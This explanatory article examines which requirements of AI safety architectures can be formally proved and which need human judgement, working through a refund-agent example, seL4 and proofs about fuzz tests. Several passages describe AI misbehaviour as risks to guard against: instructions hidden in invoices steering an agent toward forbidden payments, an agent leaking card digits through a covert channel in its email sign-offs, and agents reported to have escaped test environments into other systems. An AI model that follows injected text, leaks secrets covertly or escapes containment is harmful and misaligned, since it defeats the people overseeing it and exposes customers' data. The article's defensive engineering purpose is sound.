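# Which properties of AI safety architectures can be formally verified, and which need human judgement

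## What does it mean to verify a property of an AI safety architecture?

An AI safety architecture is the set of parts meant to keep an AI system safe: the trained model, the software around it, the limits on its actions, the people who oversee it and the organisation responsible for it. Engineers can state some requirements for these parts mathematically and have a computer check a proof that the system meets them. This is called formal verification, which is routine in chip design and has long been used for software. Other requirements depend on people deciding, interpreting or weighing something.

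Interest in proof has grown with AI agents, which are models that take actions through software tools as well as answering questions. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists properties that researchers would like to prove, such as that an agent can operate only within approved systems or that limits on data leaving a network hold. But it also notes that proof secures only what someone can define formally.

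### The layers and a running example

The model at the centre is a neural network that reads text and images and proposes what to do next. Ordinary software passes documents to the model, carries out the proposed actions and keeps a log. Action limits are rules about which proposals that software will carry out. Human overseers approve, interrupt or review. The organisation hires the overseers, sets their targets and pays for the mistakes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, uses a similarly broad definition of an AI system, which includes approval processes, procurement and people's incentives.

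Suppose a company uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads invoices and customers' messages, works out what the company owes and issues the payment. The company has eight requirements:

1. The agent pays no refund above 500 euros without a recorded human approval.
2. Card numbers never reach an outside address.
3. Every action leaves a log entry that nobody can alter unnoticed.
4. The stop button ends all activity within two seconds.
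5. Slight changes to an invoice image do not change the amount that the agent reads.
6. The agent does not mislead customers.
7. The approver understands the refund in question and is free to refuse it.
8. Someone answers for wrongful refunds, and the firm learns from them.

These requirements concern different layers, and a proof about one layer rarely carries over to another. Requirement 5 is about the neural network, while Requirement 1 is about the payment software. A network that read every invoice perfectly could still request an unapproved payment. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) notes that existing proofs about neural networks concern the robustness of a single network, whereas a bank wants to know that its agent never approves a loan above the applicant's debt-to-income threshold.

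Verifying each layer separately would not show that the whole architecture is safe either. Kroll and colleagues stress that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because the danger can lie in how the components interact. At the refund company, the approval form might work as specified and the log might be complete, but a manager's target of 300 approvals a day would leave the approver about a minute and a half for each.

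### What goes into a proof

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ. A program then checks whether S satisfies Φ in E and outputs yes or no. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, a sequence of steps that ends in a violation of Φ.

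For the refund agent, S describes what the payment software does on each command. E, the world model, describes everything the software interacts with: customers, the approver's clicks, the bank and the clock. Φ, the specification, is one of the requirements written precisely enough for a machine to check.

The cautious way to write E is to let the environment do anything. This works for requirement 1, which doesn't depend on customers behaving well, but not for requirement 4, because the two-second deadline is impossible to prove if the network may delay the stop signal forever. The proof needs an assumption about how fast signals travel, and it holds only where that assumption does. In more complex settings, such as a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even list the relevant variables, and an environment model that permits every conceivable behaviour produces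 so many false alarms there that verification becomes useless.

Φ can also be wrong. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it is the right system to build. A proof helps only with verification. In *Understanding Cedar policies*, Amazon Web Services' documentation for a language of permission rules, a written requirement limits refunds to 500 dollars or less, but the formal rule permits only amounts below 500. A customer owed exactly 500 dollars would get nothing, and a proof that the software enforces the rule would still succeed. It is only by luck that this mistake makes the rule too strict rather than too lenient. Translating requirements automatically does not remove the problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that the formal rules translation tools derive from ordinary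 language are usually well formed but much less often correct in meaning, so any proof built on them risks false assurance.

The three inputs let the company check a property in every possible case, including those it never tests. Suppose it tests the agent on 10,000 invented refund requests and sees no unapproved payment. It still doesn't know how the agent would handle a request unlike those, such as one with an instruction hidden in the small print of an invoice.

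A blog post from April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, allows a direct comparison. Ten AI agents had written a data-compression program in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and had proved that compressing and then decompressing any file under one gigabyte returns the original. The number of such files has more than two billion digits. The blogger then had another AI agent attack the program with over 105 million automated test runs, a huge effort by the standards of testing and a vanishing fraction of the cases in the theorem. The attack found no memory errors in the program's own Lean code. (Lean's type system deserves part of the credit, since the theorem concerns correct output and not memory.)

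It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that opens archive files, which had no specification. The other was in the runtime, the lower-level code that every Lean program runs on, and affected every version of Lean 4 up to that date. The runtime is part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it appears to mean. The trusted base also includes the specification, the model of the machine and environment, and the proof checker.

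Proof checkers have bugs. The security firm Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a nonsensical proof of a famous theorem. For a certain input, Lean's logical definition of one text-slicing function gave an empty string, while the compiled code gave the whole original text. Together the two results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The flaw was not in the kernel, the small core that checks proofs. Lean accepted the proof only because the proof also relied on the compiler, an extra assumption that Lean lists on request. This suggests reading the list of assumptions behind a proof and, for critical work, running a second, independent checker.

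### Safety, liveness and secrecy

Formal methods describe a system by its runs. A run is an infinite sequence of states, and a property Φ of single runs is the set of runs that the property permits. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard division of such properties:

- Φ is a safety property if every run outside Φ has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Something bad has happened, at a definite moment.
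- Φ is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that lies in Φ. Something good must happen eventually, and it is never too late.

Requirement 1 is a safety property. Once the software has paid an unapproved refund, it has violated the requirement, whatever it does later. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property. No finite record can show a violation, because the answer may still come after the record ends. Requirement 4 requires something to happen, as liveness properties do, but its deadline makes it a safety property, because a violation can be observed as soon as two seconds have passed and the agent is still working. Without the deadline it would be a liveness property, and of little use to the person pressing the button, because the agent could take arbitrarily long to stop.

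Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The division matters in practice because the two kinds of property require different proofs. To prove a safety property, one looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every possible step preserves. To prove a liveness property, one looks for a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever. The division also explains why an agent can satisfy requirements 1 and 2 by doing nothing.

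Secrecy fits neither class. Requirement 2 can be read narrowly to mean that no outgoing message contains the digits of a card number, which is a safety property. But an agent could satisfy that and still leak information by signing its emails "Kind regards" when the last digit of the customer's card is even and "Best wishes" when it is odd. Each email looks normal, and the leak appears only when one compares runs that differ in the card number and finds that outsiders see different things. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) introduced the term hyperproperty for a condition on the whole set of a system's runs. One version of secrecy in their paper requires that any two runs that start out looking the same to an outsider continue to look the same.

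Because secrecy depends on comparing runs, a program that watches only one run has to enforce something stricter, such as a ban on all outside messages after the agent has opened a card record. For the same reason, secrecy can be lost when a design is made more specific. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but a version that always outputs the secret bit stays within the permitted behaviour and reveals the secret. Safety properties of single runs still hold when a design is narrowed in this way.

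### A proof in miniature

Requirement 1 is simple enough to prove on paper. Let A be the set of refunds above 500 euros that have an approval, and P the set of refunds above 500 euros that the software has paid. The specification is P ⊆ A, which means that every refund in P has an approval. Both sets start empty, and the model allows two kinds of step.

- approve(r) adds the refund r to A.
- pay(r) adds r to P if r is in A, and otherwise does nothing.

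P ⊆ A holds at the start because P is empty. An "approve" step preserves it because A grows and P stays the same. A "pay" step preserves it because either nothing changes or P gains a refund that the software has just found in A. So P ⊆ A is an invariant, and by induction it holds after any number of steps in any order.

This argument does not depend on how the language model behaves. Hidden text in an invoice may cause the model to request the same forbidden payment repeatedly, but the check on "pay" will refuse it each time. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) calls such a set of permitted states a safety envelope, and observes that verification then focuses on a small mechanism rather than the open-ended generator. This makes such proofs feasible even for systems built on models that nobody fully understands.

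The proof also does not rule out every improper refund. P is a set, so paying the same refund twice leaves it unchanged, and the invariant permits double payment. Three refunds of 400 euros for one 1,200-euro invoice never enter P, so the invariant does not cover them. The model also allows the agent to call "approve" itself, so the word "human" in requirement 1 depends on the assumption that the environment lets only a person trigger that step.

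### Two ways to break it

Now suppose a developer adds a faster operation, pay_batch(R), which adds a whole list R of refunds to P without checking A. The proof fails, with a one-step counterexample. Starting with P and A both empty, a batch payment of one large refund r gives P = {r} while A is still empty. From this, the developer can see that pay_batch needs to check A.

A batch route is dangerous when it exists in the company but not in the formal model, such as an old nightly file that the bank still accepts. The proof would still succeed, but money could leave through that route. The company needs complete mediation, which means that no action can take effect without first passing through the runtime monitor, a program that receives each proposed action and can block it. AWS's *Temporal policies* documents real gaps of this sort in a commercial product. The product's history-based rules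 do not control requests between components in different accounts or regions. The caller also supplies the session number, so anyone can reset their count against any rate limit by opening a new session.

Suppose we instead let approvers change their minds by adding an operation, withdraw(r), that removes r from A. If an approver withdraws approval after the software has paid the refund, r is in P but no longer in A. The invariant is then false, even though nobody has broken requirement 1 as most people would understand it. The fault is in the specification, which can be fixed in several ways.

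One could keep a separate set H of everything anyone has ever approved and require P ⊆ H. That restores the proof, but a system that pays after the approver has withdrawn approval would also meet the requirement. One could instead forbid withdrawal after payment. That preserves P ⊆ A, but an approver who spots a fraud an hour after payment has no way to record it. Or one could require only that r be in A at the moment of payment. The company probably meant this last requirement, but that can't be determined from the mathematics.

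Commercial rule languages already offer the choice. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives one formula for an approval that a single payment uses up and another for an approval that stays valid until something invalidates it. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a guide to its language for rules about an agent's past actions, includes a rule much like requirement 1, under which a refund above 500 dollars needs a supervisor's approval for that charge, recorded within the last 30 minutes. The formal version ties the approval to the charge and not to the amount. Taken alone, it would let one approval cover two large refunds on the same charge.

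### Where human judgement comes in

Human judgement here means a decision that nobody has reduced to a machine-checkable rule. Deciding what "approved" should mean is a judgement about what to require. Such judgements come before any proof, and they can depend on a single word. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes three transfers of 2,000 dollars that arrive at once under a cap of 5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet. A rule that adds up requested transfers blocks the third. Both rules are precise, but someone has to recognise that only the second enforces the cap.

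A system can be engineered perfectly to meet a badly chosen requirement. Kroll and colleagues describe a health-care model in the United States that used patients' past costs as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients had received less care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers missed this even though they were worried about bias. A proof that the software predicted costs correctly would not have fixed the underestimate.

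After a requirement is settled, each case still has to be interpreted. Everyone at the company may agree on requirement 6 and still disagree about whether "your refund is on its way" misleads a customer whose payment is waiting for approval. Software can replace the reader's judgement with a score. For example, one rule in AWS's guide rejects a dispute filing when a detector reports at least 0.2 confidence that the text contains a Social Security number. The comparison with 0.2 is exact, but the score is only the detector's estimate of whether the text contains such a number.

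Setting that threshold means weighing the extra harmless filings that a lower one would turn away against the extra numbers that a higher one would let through. The 500-euro limit is the same kind of decision, since a lower limit sends more refunds to the approver and leaves less time for each. Organisations often weigh such risks badly. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations multiplying the small failure probabilities of separate components and then ignoring the tiny result. Suppose the agent misreads one invoice in a hundred and the approver overlooks one error in a hundred. Multiplying these rates gives one wrongful refund in 10,000. But if the approver sees only the amount the agent has read, not the invoice, they will catch almost none of the agent's errors, and the true rate will be close to one in a hundred.

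## What makes a property a good candidate for formal proof?

The refund company's approval rule took only a few lines to prove, but nobody would know how to start proving that the agent never misleads a customer. Most requirements fall between these two, and a company would like to know which ones are worth trying to prove before it pays for the work.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a workshop where one group rated several whole systems from 0 to 5 on traits such as how much control a human has and how quickly they would have to take over. The group then looked for verification techniques that suit those traits. The scores measure how much a system needs safety or security, but not whether a particular requirement on it can be proved.

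The seven criteria below apply to single requirements. They are a synthesis, since no one source gives the whole list.

1. Competent readers apply the property alike.
2. Engineers have a model of the system and its environment, and know how far the model is wrong.
3. Every route to a violation passes through the verified part.
4. The proof is feasible at this size.
5. The requirement changes more slowly than engineers can redo the proof.
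6. The specification is much shorter than the implementation, so reviewing it is the easier task.
7. One violation costs enough to justify the work.

A requirement can do reasonably well on six of these and still be a poor candidate because of the one it fails.

### Meaning, models and ways round

Even an electoral law, which seems ideal for formal proof because it turns vote counts into seats by arithmetic, can leave open a choice that affects who is elected. Coppola (2026), in *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, ran three readings of Italy's law on the votes of the 2022 general election. Officials share out seats within each constituency and skip any party that has already reached its national total, but the law doesn't fix how the calculations for different constituencies interleave. If officials finish one constituency before starting the next, reversing the order of constituencies replaces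 six deputies with six others. The reading that officials use in practice gives the same result in any order, barring ties, but it elects four people whom the one-at-a-time reading, run in the official order, would leave out.

The clause uses only familiar words, so even a careful reader could miss the problem. Someone with authority can resolve it by choosing an interpretation, and Coppola proves that the interpretation used in practice doesn't depend on order.

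A company can easily check whether a requirement has more than one interpretation by asking two people to formalise it separately. Legally trained coders who did this with the Australian Copyright Act produced different versions unless they had first agreed on key terms, according to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026). In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three AI models judge whether various answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. The scenarios were built to force conflicts between values, so agreement on everyday requests is probably higher. But much of the disagreement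 came from different interpretations of the rules, and a proof needs one interpretation.

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) stresses that even a perfectly clear property needs a model that matches the deployed system. Tools for verifying neural networks can fail this requirement. Engineers can state exactly what it means for a small network to be robust, and the tools can check it, but they bound the output the network would have at full precision, while real computers round. Rounding makes even the order of a sum matter. In standard double precision, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect and exploit such features of the machine they run on, and these networks fooled every verifier in the study. Such a network is unlikely to be built by accident, but a dishonest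 supplier might build one deliberately. Taking the rounding into account would repair the proofs, though Szász and colleagues argue that this needs far more computation.

For some properties, nobody has even a rough model. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, discusses a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove each sequence safe for humans. The speaker objects that biologists don't know what much of human genetic material does, so the proof would need something like a thousand years of progress first. He also objects more generally that if a proof relies on a world model, somebody still has to show that the model matches the world.

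*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows how a system can fail despite a proof. The researchers examined three systems that keep several computers in agreement and that had machine-checked proofs. In more than eight months, they found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the thin unverified layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk. In Verdi, one of the three systems, a client could hide a second command inside the name of the item it was requesting. The unverified layer let the command through, and the server then gave wrong answers even though the theorem about Verdi's core was still true.

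### Size, change and cost

Robustness is as easy to state for a huge network as for a tiny one. But according to *Formal Verification is Overrated*, even a model with a few billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is far too large for verification tools.

The practical limit on formal proof is moving for ordinary software, because AI is reducing the effort required. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than 30 verified systems in real use and puts the effort behind seL4, the core of an operating system, at 31.2 person-years. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025), Mike Dodds of the verification company Galois reported that an AI coding agent could complete many complex proof steps while he acted as its project manager. By the following spring, ten agents had proved the compression program described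 earlier. Easier proof-writing probably helps less with large neural networks, where the obstacle is the amount of computation, not a shortage of people who can write proofs.

A property is also a poor candidate if the requirement changes faster than it can be proved. If the company's fraud team rewrites its list of suspicious refund patterns every Monday and a new proof takes two weeks, each proof would describe rules that the company has already dropped. Even small changes can take a lot of extra work. When Galois verified AWS LibCrypto, Amazon's encryption library, it proved its main theorems once for fixed key sizes and once for any size. The two versions looked almost the same, but the second took nearly as much work as the first, as Dodds recounts in Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*. The component can change too. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured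 Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many AI applications rely on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. A proof about the old model would not cover the new one.

A person has to check that the specification is right, because no proof can establish that. Fonseca and colleagues note that specifications are often smaller and simpler than the code, which is why reading them gives developers confidence. A specification for calculating French taxes would lack this advantage. The tax code runs to about 3,500 pages, according to *Programming Languages and Law* (2022), and the tax authority uses a program to calculate what each taxpayer owes. Even if lawyers agreed on every clause, a specification of the correct amount would have to repeat nearly every rule in the program, so a reviewer would gain little by reading it instead of the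 program. Researchers working with the authority still hope to prove the program correct, and have started by formally defining the language it is written in. That definition is much less to review than the tax code.

Finally, some proofs are possible but not worth the money. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), Dodds gives the example of GCC, a widely used compiler. Researchers know roughly how to verify it because they have already verified a different compiler, but the work would be very expensive and the benefit wouldn't justify it. The trade-off is different for the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where Huang and colleagues record 250 person-years of effort. High stakes alone don't ensure that engineers use formal methods, however. In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann observes that these methods are uncommon even among engineers who build medical devices and aircraft.

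If AI keeps reducing the work that proofs take, fewer requirements will be ruled out because the system is too large, changes too often or takes too much effort to verify. Most exclusions will then be because the requirement is hard to state formally, the system lacks an accurate model, or the guarantee can be bypassed. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* already treats proof as abundant and shared models of real systems as scarce. The field has dozens of incompatible formal models of the C programming language alone.

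### Five challenges for verified AI

Components that learn make several of these criteria harder to meet. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry name five challenges for what they call verified AI. Their example is a car that brakes automatically when a neural network detects an obstacle on camera.

- Environment modelling. This is the difficulty with rush-hour traffic described earlier.
- Specification. Nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like, so "the network recognises pedestrians" has nothing precise to check against.
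- Modelling of learned components. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256^1,800,000 different values, and the network that reads it may have tens of millions of parameters. Some networks also go on learning in use, so the thing under study changes.
- Scalable engines. Tools need to search these enormous spaces, and to combine proofs about separate parts into a proof about the whole car.
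- Correct-by-construction design. Engineers would prefer to build a component that satisfies its specification from the outset, but methods for doing this with learned components are still young.

Their answer to the specification problem is useful well beyond cars. They start by requiring the whole car to keep a minimum distance from every object, then work back to what the network has to get right, so they don't need to define a pedestrian. The refund company could do the same. It has no formal definition of reading an invoice correctly, but it can require that total refunds on an order never exceed what its own sales records show the customer paid. The payment software can enforce that. A misread invoice could still cost the company money, but no more than the customer paid for the order.

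### Systems that have no specification

Dodds argues in *Specifications Don't Exist* that most systems could not be verified at any price, because nobody can write down what they are supposed to do. He contrasts GCC with a web browser. Enough money would buy a verified compiler, but mathematicians wouldn't know what to prove about a browser. He finds that the most useful specifications tend to be mathematically clean and easy to reason about. They describe behaviour at a clear boundary, have broad agreement from designers and users, and change little as the system evolves. Compilers, encryption libraries and operating-system kernels fit this description, and they are also the areas where verification has succeeded.

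PDF has proved hard to formalise, even though it has a well-maintained standard and many implementations. Galois spent several years on a specification that matched neither how real PDF readers behave nor how people thought they should behave. The makers of PDF readers want every document to open, so their programs repair faulty files, each in a slightly different way. Most files in a large collection are not known to be either good or bad.

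This affects the refund agent because many invoices arrive as PDFs. The agent's software and the approver's viewer could show different amounts for the same faulty file, and no specification would settle which amount is right.

Dodds's argument seems correct for the agent as a whole. Nobody could write a complete specification of handling refunds well, which involves reading angry emails and working out what is fair. But a proof doesn't need a complete specification. Dodds gives the example of the programming language Rust, whose compiler guarantees that a program makes no memory errors, even though it has no description of what the program is for. The approval rule P ⊆ A is also a partial specification.

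The company also designs its own payment interface and can limit it to a handful of operations, whereas browsers and PDF readers have to handle whatever pages and files other people produce. Dodds doubts that insisting on a rigorous specification from the start would be worthwhile for most systems, but it probably would be for a small program that protects a bank account.

His argument still applies to borderline cases under even a narrow rule. The company may never have considered whether a voucher or a goodwill credit counts as a refund. Dodds describes clients who answer such questions with "I don't know" and then ask how long this is going to take.

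### The same property in different places

How easy a property is to prove can depend on which component has to satisfy it. Requirement 2 says that card numbers never reach an outside address. Engineers currently have no hope of proving this by analyzing the language model, because they would have to show that no input leads it to write out a card number. But they can easily prove the narrow version of the requirement for a mail gateway that blocks any message containing the digits.

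Whether a property is suitable for proof depends on both the component and the assumptions. For example, a robustness proof can succeed for exact arithmetic and fail for the same network on a real computer. Huang and colleagues point out that every successful proof likewise concerns a particular piece of a program, a particular specification and particular hypotheses.

Some properties are poor candidates for formal proof whatever component they are applied to. For example, there is no component for which everyone would agree on what "misleading" means. But no property is a good candidate regardless of the component.

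In practice, people forget the assumptions. For AWS LibCrypto, Galois wrote a page of 30 or 40 caveats explaining what its proofs meant. Dodds describes how such caveats get lost as the client's engineers simplify them, the chief technology officer hears only the results, and the publicity team announces that the system has no bugs. A record that says only "requirement 2: proved" already omits the caveats, so the refund company should also write down which component the proof covers and what the proof assumes.

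### Sorting the refund agent's requirements

The table below applies the criteria to the eight requirements. Software can check parts of even the hardest ones, so a requirement counts as "judgement" rather than "partly provable" if it could fail to achieve its purpose even when all its provable parts hold.

| Requirement | Outcome | What a proof can cover | What people must decide or check |
|---|---|---|---|
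| 1. Approval above 500 euros | Provable | The payment software pays no large refund without a recorded approval | That no other route to the bank exists and only approvers can approve |
| 2. Card numbers stay inside | Partly provable | No outside message contains the digits | How much indirect leakage to accept in return for a useful agent |
| 3. Tamper-evident log | Provable | The software logs each action before carrying it out, and any later change breaks a checksum | That an independent party keeps a copy of the checksums |
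| 4. Stop within two seconds | Partly provable | The agent's actions through the payment software end by the deadline | Which other activities count, and what to do with half-finished refunds |
| 5. Slight changes to an invoice image | Partly provable | In a small network, no pixel change up to a fixed size alters the amount | Which changes are slight, and whether testing is enough for a large network |
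| 6. No misleading of customers | Judgement | Amounts in messages match the company's records | Whether the message as a whole misleads |
| 7. Approver understands and is free to refuse | Judgement | The form shows the invoice, and the "refuse" button works | Whether the approver understands the refund and dares to refuse it |
| 8. Someone answers, and the firm learns | Judgement | Every refund has a named owner | Whether the owner gives a real explanation and the firm changes anything |

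### Requirement 1: approval for large refunds

Once the company has decided what a withdrawn approval means and whether to add up instalments, two programmers would probably formalise requirement 1 the same way.

The model needs only a few operations, but it should include crashes. Suppose the software sends a refund payment to the bank and crashes before recording it. After the restart, the refund looks unpaid, so the software pays it again. As noted earlier, the invariant permits this double payment. To prevent it, the software has to check with the bank whether the first payment went through before trying again. Crashes are a realistic worry even for verified systems. Fonseca and colleagues found three of Verdi's bugs in its recovery code.

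Closing off other routes requires the payment software to hold the only credentials for the company's bank account. This is a fact about the company, not the program, but an auditor can check it with the bank.

The property easily meets the remaining criteria. The proof is short and doesn't depend on the limit being 500, so the company can raise the limit without redoing it. The encryption library's proof was harder to reuse after a change. The specification fits on one line, while the payment software might take a thousand. A violation could also be expensive, because an agent under an attacker's control could request large refunds all night.

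Software can't fully verify the remaining term, "human". It can check that an approval carries the approver's cryptographic key, but not whether the approver has lent the key to a second AI agent to save time. The proof would still hold if they had, but *AI Security Priorities* warns that AI agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots, so the second agent might well approve the first one's mistakes.

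### Requirement 4: the stop button

A workable formal version of requirement 4 is that none of the agent's actions is still running more than two seconds after someone presses the button. Timing properties can be proved for deployed software. Huang and colleagues list timing among the verified properties of SHOLIS, a British naval system for helicopter operations, with 27,000 lines of code and 19 person-years of effort.

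The obvious design sends a stop signal over the network, so it relies on the earlier assumption that signals arrive in time. The server code in Chapar, another system that Fonseca and colleagues examined, was similarly written for a reliable network, and a single lost packet could prevent clients from ever seeing an update.

It is safer to make silence mean stop. A controller next to the button keeps issuing permits, each stamped with an expiry time one second ahead, and the payment software starts an action only while it holds a valid permit. When someone presses the button, the controller stops issuing them. Suppose the controller takes at most 0.1 seconds to react, the clocks on the two machines differ by at most 0.1 seconds, and no action takes longer than 0.5 seconds. The last action then ends no later than

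0.1 + 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.7 seconds

after the press, even if the network loses every message. The proof now depends on the clocks, the controller's reaction time and the length of an action, which engineers can measure and limit, and no longer on the network. The price is that a network failure of more than about a second halts the agent when nobody wanted it to stop.

The proof leaves people to decide what "all activity" covers. The bank will keep processing a transfer it has already accepted. The agent may also have asked an outside mailing service to write to 200 customers tomorrow morning, and the permits don't affect that service. Someone has to decide which of these the button should cancel, and arrange with the bank and the mailing service how to do it.

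### Requirement 7: an approver who understands

Requirement 7 is short, and violating it could do as much harm as a missing approval, but it is a poor candidate for formal proof because competent readers apply it differently. Two managers could watch the same approver at work and disagree about whether she understood the refund. Nobody has a model of human understanding with known errors, either. AI systems raise a similar difficulty. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates their behavioural properties, which are hard to validate, from their cognitive properties, which researchers don't yet know how to define rigorously.

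The company could substitute something that software can check. The form could display the original invoice, keep the "approve" button disabled for 30 seconds and require a written reason. A proof could establish that no approval gets through unless these conditions are met, but an approver could meet them by waiting 30 seconds and typing "ok". *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a similar limit in law, where software can check that an argument addresses every required factor in the right order, but applying an open-ended standard still takes human judgement.

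Part of an approver's freedom to refuse can also be proved. Engineers can prove that the "refuse" button works and that the software never pays a refund after a refusal, but not that an approver who refuses often will still get a good performance review. The volume of requests may also put pressure on approvers. *AI Security Priorities* describes reviewer fatigue and rubber-stamping as a systemic risk when people have to authorise large numbers of actions they didn't initiate.

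The software checks are still worth having, since an approver who has never seen the invoice can't understand the refund. To find out what the checks don't cover, someone has to talk to the approvers and look at what happened to the ones who said no.

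## What can be proved about the software around the model?

The refund agent's language model runs inside ordinary software. An operating system separates the agent's process from the payment software, a parser turns incoming invoices into data, a cryptographic library protects the connection to the bank, and a serving program loads the model and runs it. The proof of the approval rule assumed that all of them work correctly. If a malformed invoice lets an attacker take over the parser, and the parser can read the payment software's memory, the attacker can copy the bank credentials and never needs to call "pay".

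The software around the model meets most of the criteria for a good candidate for formal verification, and the main obstacle used to be cost. In 2026, AI agents began producing machine-checked proofs about widely used programs, in one case within four weeks, so it now matters more what such proofs establish.

### Isolation and the seL4 kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine. It decides which program may read which memory, so every barrier between programs depends on it. In 2026 AI companies disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and into other systems, which is a good reason to want a proof of isolation.

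The standard example is seL4, a deliberately small kernel whose developers finished their main proof in 2009. It was the first verified general-purpose kernel, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code, by the figures in *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). (The 31.2 person-years mentioned earlier probably include work other than the proof.)

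The central theorem concerns refinement. The developers wrote an abstract specification of how the kernel should respond to each request from a program, and proved that the C code never does anything else:

behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours that the specification permits

The kernel can't crash under the specification, so the C code can't crash either. The proof also rules out common programming errors such as writing past the end of a buffer.

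The developers later proved that a program can't change memory it has no right to write to, or learn the contents of memory it has no right to read. The second property is a form of secrecy, and it can hold for a specification but fail for the C code, because the code might implement a choice the specification left open in a way that leaks information. The developers therefore removed any such choices from the specification before they proved secrecy.

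The 2009 theorem assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly code were correct. A later proof about the compiled program removed the assumption about the compiler. The theorem also depends on devices such as network cards accessing only the memory assigned to them, because a device that writes directly to memory bypasses the kernel. The secrecy result doesn't cover timing, so a program may be able to infer what another program is doing from how long its own memory accesses take. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, used timing to read data across barriers between programs.

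The refund company could use such a kernel to put the agent in one compartment and the payment software, with the bank credentials, in another. Under the theorem's assumptions, even an attacker with full control of the agent's compartment couldn't read the credentials. But the kernel enforces whatever access rights the company sets. If an engineer gives the agent's compartment access to the credentials to make debugging easier, the kernel will allow it without contradicting the theorem.

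Few AI agents run on seL4, though. Most run on Linux, whose source code is thousands of times longer. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists as a separate obstacle that people may not adopt verified code even when it exists.

Kernel proofs seem to be starting to require less work. Researchers have since verified xv6, a small teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly, in 102 days, including the time spent building their proof framework. Any comparison with seL4's 20 person-years would have to account for team size. But xv6 also runs on several processor cores at once, a complication the original seL4 proof didn't involve.

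### Turning tests into theorems

A parser is usually the first code to handle whatever a stranger sends. For example, many electronic invoices are XML files, and many programs read XML with a library called libexpat. If a bug in the library causes it to write past the end of a buffer when it reads a crafted file, the sender may be able to run their own code on the recipient's server.

Developers look for such bugs by fuzzing. A fuzz test is a short program that passes a string of bytes to one part of a library. A fuzzer runs the test on huge numbers of semi-random strings to see whether anything crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this continuously for open-source libraries. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs for 239 of these tests, from 123 libraries, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports.

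To turn a test into a theorem, one keeps the test program and replaces the random inputs with all possible inputs. Let T be the compiled test program. A fuzzer runs T on a sample of strings, whereas the theorem has this form:

for every input x under 64 MB, T exits normally when it runs on x

"Exits normally" means exits without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a check a programmer has written into the code.

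The proof needs a mathematical description of what each machine instruction does. Anthropic and Theorem used one for a RISC-V processor running Linux (RISC-V is an open chip design). Anthropic's model Claude then had to show that no instruction can do harm in any state the program can reach. For a loop that copies characters into a 100-byte buffer, this means finding an invariant such as 0 ≤ i < 100, where i is the position of each write.

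A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), says these proofs total about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq. It gives about 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 instructions, or some 33 lines of proof per instruction. The work also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) concludes that proofs of this kind no longer take years of expert effort, and these figures support that conclusion for this property.

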